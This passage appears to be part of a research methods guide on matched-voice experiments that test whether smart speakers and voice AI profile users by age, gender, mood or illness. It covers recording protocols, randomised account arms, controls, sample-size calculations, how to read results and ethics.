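Speech recognition software should also produce identical transcripts for both groups. If it makes more mistakes with older speakers, an assistant might treat them differently because it received the wrong words, not because it estimated their age. Wei and colleagues used two recognisers and accepted the better transcript of each recording. For 91% of the English recordings, that transcript had no errors. When people listened to a sample of the other 9%, they judged 83% of those recordings correct, so most of the mistakes came from the recognisers. Someone should therefore listen to each mismatched recording before discarding it.

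### A set of 24 voices

Suppose researchers want to know whether an assistant treats older people differently because of their voices. They recruit 12 people aged 70 to 80 and 12 aged 25 to 35, with six women and six men in each group. All 24 have the same regional accent, and none has a cold. Each person reads the same 20 commands, such as "set a timer for 20 minutes" and "turn on the lamp", which gives 480 recordings. The commands don't mention pills, school, grandchildren or anything else that might suggest the speaker's age.

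Everyone records the wake word and the commands in the same room, at the same distance from the same microphone. Older and younger readers alternate through the day, so a change in traffic noise cannot affect only one group. If someone misreads a command, they repeat it.

The researchers then set every recording to the same loudness. A recording that is 6 decibels too quiet needs its signal multiplied by

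10^(6/20) ≈ 2

To make recordings equally loud, researchers measure loudness only where the person is speaking. Otherwise, someone who pauses often would have a low average, and the correction would make their speech too loud. Amplifying a quiet voice also amplifies the background noise, so quiet readers could end up with noisier recordings. Recording in a very quiet room keeps this effect small, and adding the same faint noise to every recording afterwards helps hide any remaining difference. If older people speak more softly, equalizing loudness also removes that real difference, so the experiment can test only other features of the voice.

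Testers also need to decide whether to match the readers' pace, since Wei and colleagues found that changing the speed of speech affected models more than changing its volume. If older readers take 2.4 seconds to say a command and younger readers take 2.0, the natural recordings test the whole voice, including its pace. Testers can make a second set in which both groups take 2.2 seconds, by slowing down the younger readers' recordings and speeding up the older readers'. Altering both groups' recordings prevents processing artefacts from appearing in only one group. If the assistant responds differently to the two groups in the natural set but not in the adjusted one, pace is the likely reason.

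One loudspeaker plays all the recordings from the same position and at the same volume. A small loudspeaker may weaken low frequencies, so the researchers record what reaches the smart speaker and repeat their acoustic measurements on that recording.

The blind listeners should easily tell the groups apart, since the age gap of about 45 years is far larger than listeners' usual errors. Two independent age models should also separate them. A third classifier receives only the sound in the gaps between words and predicts each reader's age group after training on the other 23 readers. It should be right for about 12 of the 24. Guessing would produce 17 or more correct answers only about 3% of the time, so a score that high would suggest that the background noise or the room differs between the groups.

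If one reader's "lamp" keeps coming out as "lamb", that reader can record the command again. If the new recording has the same problem, the researchers should drop the command for all 24 readers. Dropping it for only one reader would mean the groups no longer say the same words, and dropping the reader could remove one of the oldest-sounding voices.

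## How to run a matched-voice test on a smart speaker

Researchers need recordings of older and younger people saying the same commands. They also need accounts that differ only in the voice, because a profile can change for other reasons, such as Google's default labels and slow updates.

This example tests whether sounding older or younger changes Google's home ownership label. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues found that spoken questions suited to a renter changed this label from the default "homeowners" to "renters" on 80% of accounts, so speech can affect it. Younger adults are more likely to rent, so a system that estimated age from the voice might treat a young voice as a sign of renting. The label is only an indirect sign of age, but none of the eight categories in Ma and Chen's audit measures age directly.

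### The protocol

1. Before playing any command, the team publishes its plan. The plan names the main outcome, the day of the final reading, the statistical test and the reasons for excluding an account.
2. The team creates 168 accounts, each with its own phone number. All have the same birth date, country and privacy settings.
3. A computer randomly assigns the accounts to seven arms of 24. It works in blocks of seven accounts created on the same day, with one account from each block in each arm.
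4. The team resets identical speakers to factory settings and links one to each account. All the speakers connect from the same city.
5. Nobody uses the accounts for a week. The team records any default labels that appear.
6. For four weeks, software plays five commands a day to each speaker at fixed times. No speaker can pick up another's commands.
7. The team records every account's labels daily until four weeks after the last command.
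8. People who do not know which arm an account belongs to code the results.

The schedule gives each account 140 commands, nearly three times as many as Ma and Chen had played when they saw labels change. The final wait allows for the 18-day average delay that Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues measured.

The blocks protect the comparison from changes in Google's software. In Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues' voice experiments, the accuracy of four labels fell from 80% to 20% between spring 2023 and summer 2024. A team that tested younger voices in the first period and older voices in the second could have mistaken this drop for an effect of age. With 42 speakers, a team could run six complete blocks at a time and finish in four rounds of nine weeks each.

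Giving each account its own internet address is safer for this test. If Google treated all the accounts as one household, an older voice on one might affect the labels on another. Iqbal and colleagues gave each persona its own address in the same area, while Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues used one address for all accounts. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues also acknowledge that reusing devices may have contaminated their profiles, so a device should move to a different arm in each round.

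Giving every account the same birth date removes one difference between the arms, but it may also hide an effect, because a company that already has a customer's stated age has less reason to estimate it from the voice.

### What each arm rules out

The neutral commands are requests such as "set a timer." The revealing ones are questions a renter might ask, such as how to get a deposit back from a landlord.

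| Arm | Voice | Commands | What it helps to rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 12 people aged 70 to 80 | Neutral | With the next arm, an effect of the words |
| Younger | 12 people aged 25 to 35 | Neutral | With the previous arm, an effect of the words |
| Second younger set | 12 other people aged 25 to 35 | Neutral | Peculiarities of the first younger group |
| Typed | None | Neutral | An effect of using the assistant at all |
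| Silent | None | None | Default labels and changes that need no activity |
| Older, revealing | Same as the older arm | Revealing | A test too weak to detect anything |
| Younger, revealing | Same as the younger arm | Revealing | A test too weak to detect anything |

The arms with revealing words are the positive control, a condition that should produce a change if the experiment works. If questions about landlords do not affect the label, the team may have stopped too early, or the commands may not have reached the profiling system. Finding no effect of the voice would then mean very little. Even if words do change the label, the company might use the voice for something else.

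The second younger set shows how much two groups can differ when their ages are the same. *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Herron, Richard and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar check. Voices change little in middle age, so if a speech recogniser appears to favour one middle-aged group over another, the groups were probably not balanced properly.

Typed commands give the assistant the same words without the voice. In early tests, Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues found that assistants handled typed and spoken input the same way, but a team would need to repeat that check on newer assistants.

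Crossing voice with words also allows the team to measure whether the voice changes the effect of the words. With R as the share of accounts labelled "renters", this is a difference in differences:

(R older, revealing − R younger, revealing) − (R older, neutral − R younger, neutral)

*Almost Human, Except When It Matters* uses a similar subtraction to measure how much voice systems improve on what the words alone would achieve. Grok Voice scored 0.32 on cases with a cue in the sound, but it did no better than the words-only comparison. Detecting a difference in differences takes about twice as many accounts per arm as detecting a simple difference of the same size.

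*Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen* shows why a comparison voice is essential. The researchers told OpenAI's GPT Realtime 2, acting as a bank officer, to pay attention to how a caller sounded. It referred the money transfer to other staff in three of five runs with a frightened caller and three of five with a calm one. Without the calm caller for comparison, the referrals could have looked like a response to fear.

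### Choosing an outcome for each trait

Google's visible labels do not cover health, mood or confidence, so a test of those traits has to measure other outcomes. It also needs requests that can reasonably have more than one answer, such as "play some music", which gives an assistant far more opportunity to treat people differently than a request for a timer does.

| Trait | Where an effect might appear | Suitable neutral request |
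|---|---|---|
| Gender | Gender label, if the user declared none | "Set a timer for 20 minutes" |
| Age | Home ownership or parenting label, safety advice | "How do I use a power drill?" |
| Illness | Offers of remedies, advertisements | "What should I have for dinner?" |
| Mood | Choice of music, tone of the reply | "Play some music" |
| Confidence | Whether the assistant asks for confirmation | "Turn off the oven" |

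Google's policy excludes health from ad targeting, according to Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues. Spoken replies and recommendations are therefore more promising places than ads to look for an effect of a hoarse voice.

Amazon has no page that displays its inferences, so researchers have to request an account's data. One file, AmazonAudiences, lists the customer's inferred interests, and another lists advertisers that include the customer in their target audience. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues found no demographic labels in these files except a gender the customer had declared. Shopping commands are a suitable positive control for Alexa because they produced the expected interest on every account, after 7.7 days on average.

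Amazon may have inferred interests even if it returns no interest file. When Iqbal and colleagues made a second request after using the skills, they received no interest file for five of their ten accounts, including one for which Amazon had previously listed interests. The plan should state how the team will count missing files.

Advertisements are harder to analyse because nobody knows beforehand which ones an older voice might attract. *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings* (2014) describes AdFisher, a tool that randomly assigns simulated users to treatments and records their Google ad settings and the advertisements they receive. AdFisher can use machine learning to find a measure that separates the groups. A team can avoid mistaking chance for a pattern by searching for differences in half of the accounts and testing them in the other half.

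Spoken replies arrive at once, so the team can play every voice to the assistant many times in random order, starting a new conversation and clearing the assistant's memory each time. It should use several kinds of request, because testing only one could understate the effect of the voice. When Lin and colleagues compared men's and women's voices, 12 models' answers differed by an average of about 14 points on a 100-point scale for suggested hobbies, but only 2 for reviews of job candidates.

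Software can code thousands of replies, but people need to check its work. Lin and colleagues used a language model to extract details such as hobbies and occupations, and a person agreed with 97.2% of 2,280 entries. In a matched-voice test, the person checking should receive only the reply, because the recorded command would reveal which arm it came from. The team should also count unusable answers as a separate result. In *Almost Human, Except When It Matters*, one system gave no recognisable option in 248 of 309 cases. If such answers are more common for older voices, leaving them out would make the arms less comparable.

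An assistant can detect a trait without changing its reply. In *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen*, all four systems ended an emergency call with a crying person who insisted that nothing was wrong, although three of them recognised the distress when asked. A team can therefore also ask the assistant directly, "How old do I sound?" The script should still be neutral, because the words can affect the answer. When older-sounding voices read lines written for a young child, GPT Realtime 2 gave a child's age in all 40 runs, while Gemini 3.1 Flash Live gave an adult's age in 19.

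Checking whether the assistant can detect the trait also helps to interpret a null result. *MedVoiceBias* (Tam and Chen, 2025) tested whether a patient's emotional tone affected audio models' surgery recommendations, and for most models it made little difference. But when asked directly, four of the six models identified the emotion less than 18% of the time, and a fifth model scored zero. Their steady recommendations do not show that they would treat patients fairly if they could recognise emotion.

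### When the assistant mishears some voices

If an assistant transcribes "turn off the vent" as "turn off the rent" more often for older people, their profiles could change even if the company never analyses anyone's voice.

Studies disagree on whether speech recognisers understand older people less well. *How to Evaluate Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025) summarises earlier work in which recognisers did worst with children, followed by teenagers, then older adults, and best with other adults. However, *Sonos Voice Control Bias Assessment Dataset* (Sekkat, Leroy and colleagues, 2024) reports that when people read music commands, the odds that the system understood a command completely were 1.7 times as high for those aged 55 or over as for those aged 17 to 28.

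Sekkat and colleagues' result is especially relevant because they tested voice-assistant commands and measured whether the system identified the right action and details as well as the right words. But they used clean recordings made close to the microphone. They also treated the 94,504 test recordings as independent, though only 572 people made them, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

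The system understood 99% of simple commands, such as turning up the volume, but only 76% of requests to play particular music. Misrecognition may therefore affect revealing questions more than neutral commands. Illness can also increase misrecognition. *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment* (2026) reports that Whisper was less accurate for older adults with dementia, and that quieter speech and higher shimmer led to more errors.

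The team should compare each account's logged commands with the script and count how many woke the device, how many were transcribed correctly and how many led to the right action. If 4% of older people's commands and 1% of younger people's have errors, an account that receives 140 commands will have about six errors in the older arm and one or two in the younger arm. If a command causes trouble in a pilot test, it is better to replace it for everyone than to discard every account with an error, because discarding those accounts would leave mainly the clearest older voices.

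If differences remain, the team can add another arm by typing the logged transcripts from the older accounts, mistakes included, into new accounts. If the new accounts change in the same way as the older ones, the misheard words are probably responsible, but if they don't change, the voice becomes a more likely explanation.

Tam and Chen included a similar condition, using automatic transcripts of the audio. The model Qwen2.5-Omni-3B recommended surgery for 97.6% of cases when it read the original text, 75.3% when it received audio and 14.8% when it read the transcripts, even though the transcripts had errors in only 6.4% of words on average. Without the transcript condition, a reader might attribute the whole drop between text and audio to the sound of the voice. The model also recommended surgery for 85.3% of cases in younger voices and 73.5% in older ones. The older voices had more transcription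 errors (8.9% against 6.1%), so unclear words may explain part of that gap.

Comparing transcripts works less well if the assistant uses an audio language model. The transcript in the user's history may come from separate software, and may not reflect how the model processed the speech.

### How many accounts the test needs

Each account counts as one observation, however many commands it receives. A hundred commands played to one account still produce only one home ownership label. To compare two shares, p₁ and p₂, with their average written p̄, the approximate number of accounts needed in each arm is

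n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

This gives the test an 80% chance (its "power") of detecting a real difference of that size at the usual threshold of p = 0.05. Fisher's exact test, which suits small groups, needs somewhat more accounts.

| Shares to tell apart | Accounts per arm, by the formula | Accounts per arm, Fisher's exact test |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 50% | 20 | About 25 |
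| 10% and 30% | 62 | About 72 |
| 10% and 20% | 199 | About 219 |

The 24 accounts per arm in the protocol can therefore detect a large effect but would often miss a moderate one. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues used ten accounts per persona. At that size, a result of 0 of 10 accounts against 4 of 10 gives p = 0.087 in Fisher's exact test, which many researchers would treat as no evidence of an effect. A result of 0 against 5 gives p = 0.033.

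Accounts that receive the same voice are not fully independent either. If m accounts share each voice and their results have a correlation of ρ, then N accounts provide about as much information as

N ÷ [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With 24 accounts, 12 voices and a correlation of 0.1, that is about 22. Reaching the equivalent of 62 would take 116 accounts. With a correlation of 0.5, no number of accounts would be enough, because 12 voices could never provide more information than 24 independent accounts.

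Herron and colleagues make the same point about speech recognition. If error rates vary between speakers with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, detecting a 10-point gap between two groups takes about 35 speakers per group. That figure fits a two-sided test, whereas the one-sided test they describe would need 28. With 12 speakers per group, a two-sided test would reliably detect only gaps of about 17 points or more.

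A permutation test can account for shared voices. The team repeatedly reassigns the labels "older" and "younger" to whole speakers at random and counts how often the resulting difference is at least as large as the real one. Lin and colleagues used 10,000 random reassignments. With three speakers in each group, there are only 20 possible assignments, so a two-sided p-value cannot fall below 0.10. With four in each group, there are 70 possible assignments and the minimum p-value is 0.029.

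Testing all eight of Google's categories would raise the chance of at least one false alarm to about 34%, if the tests are independent. Naming a single main outcome in advance avoids this. If all eight categories matter equally, the team can use the Holm–Bonferroni correction, as Iqbal and colleagues did for their personas. The smallest p-value must then be no more than 0.05 ÷ 8, or about 0.006. With ten accounts per arm and a count of zero in one arm, the other arm would need a count of at least 7, rather than 5, to pass.

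A large p-value does not show that the voice has no effect, since the test may have been too small to detect one. To test whether any effect is too small to matter, the team can use an equivalence test. Before the experiment, it chooses the smallest difference that would matter. It concludes that any effect is smaller than this only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within that limit in both directions. If 10% of accounts in both arms get the label, the team needs about 39 accounts per arm to rule out a difference of 20 points with 80% power, and about 155 per arm to rule out 10 points.

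### How to read the results

The table shows eight possible outcomes of the experiment, using invented data. Each cell gives the number of accounts, out of 24 in that arm, that Google labels "renters". The last two columns show the arms with revealing words.

| Likely explanation | Older | Younger | Second younger set | Typed | Silent | Older, revealing | Younger, revealing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
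| Voices of different ages affect the label differently | 2 | 12 | 11 | 2 | 2 | 17 | 21 |
| The voice has no large effect | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 19 | 20 |
| The test cannot detect anything | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Google changes the label without any activity | 12 | 11 | 12 | 11 | 12 | 20 | 21 |
| Any use of the assistant changes the label | 11 | 12 | 11 | 12 | 2 | 20 | 19 |
| Any spoken use changes the label | 12 | 11 | 12 | 2 | 2 | 19 | 20 |
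| The first younger group is unusual | 2 | 12 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 18 | 21 |
| Misheard words, or a voice that changes the effect of the words | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 20 |

In the first row, Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.003 for 2 against 12, before adjusting for shared voices. The two younger sets gave similar results, so a few unusual speakers are unlikely to be the cause. If the logged transcripts also match, this would be strong evidence that something in the voices affects the profile. It would not prove that Google estimates age, because the system might respond to pace or pitch. Repeating the test with recordings adjusted to the same pace would show whether pace matters.

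The second row is an informative null result because revealing words changed the label on most accounts. But the 90% confidence interval for the younger share minus the older share runs from about −12 to +20 percentage points, so the team could rule out an effect of 25 points but not one of 15. In the third row, the older and younger arms look almost the same as in the second, but the positive control failed, so the team has learned nothing about the voice's effect on the label.

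Without the silent accounts, a team could not distinguish the fourth row from the fifth. If the team tested only younger voices, it would get 11 or 12 "renters" in five of the eight rows, and age would be the likely reason in only one of them.

Interpreting the last row requires the transcripts. If the assistant misheard many of the older speakers' questions about landlords, recognition errors are the simplest explanation. If it transcribed them correctly, it may have given the words less weight because it inferred from an older voice that the speaker was less likely to rent.

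Real results will often be less clear. If 2 older and 7 younger accounts are labeled "renters", the team should report the difference with its confidence interval and repeat the experiment with new speakers, rather than keep adding accounts until the p-value falls below 0.05.

### What an outside test cannot show

The experiment cannot measure accuracy. The accounts don't represent real people, so a "renters" label is neither right nor wrong. Measuring accuracy would require volunteers who share both their true details and their profiles.

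The test also cannot detect an inference that the company stores but never displays or uses. For this reason, Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues describe their findings as a lower bound on profiling. Recording network traffic does not solve the problem. Iqbal and colleagues could identify the servers their Echo speakers contacted, but encryption hid the contents of the traffic.

New accounts also lack the years of purchases and searches that real customers' accounts have. A voice might affect an empty profile but not a full one, or a company might infer traits only after several months of speech. The result applies to the software in use during those nine weeks, and an update could change it.

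### Ethics and terms of service

A company's terms may forbid invented identities or automated use, so a team should get legal advice and approval from an ethics board before it starts. It can limit harm by creating only as many accounts as the calculation requires and by not placing orders or clicking on advertisements, since advertisers may pay for each click. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues ran their experiments one at a time to avoid disrupting the services.

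The people recorded need to know that the team will send their recordings to a company, which may keep them. People recorded for Sekkat and colleagues' collection explicitly agreed to the release of their recordings for research, and parents took part in recording their children. People who record themselves while ill deserve particular care, because their recordings may contain health information. The test room should be empty during playback so that the devices do not record anyone else.

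Commands that reveal something about the speaker can also rely on stereotypes, as Ma and Chen acknowledge about their own. A script in which every older person asks about pills would do this. Questions about renting avoid the problem because people of any age can rent.

### What regulators and insiders could check

Someone with access to the company's systems could answer many of these questions directly. They could make two exact copies of a test account, play an older voice to one and a younger voice to the other, and compare every stored field. This would reveal hidden labels without the long wait. They could also check company records to see which programs receive the audio, whether any of them estimates age, health or mood, and whether those estimates remain after a user deletes a recording.

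An assistant that uses an audio language model may have no stored label to find. The engineer could instead change only the voice, keeping the account, the conversation and the model's random choices the same, and compare the replies. To measure how accurately the model infers traits, the engineer could run it on recordings of people whose traits are known.

Under the GDPR, European data protection authorities can order a company to provide the information they need and can gain access to its premises and equipment. An outside experiment can help them decide what to ask for. If younger voices repeatedly changed a home ownership label, for example, an authority could ask the company which inputs it uses to assign that label.
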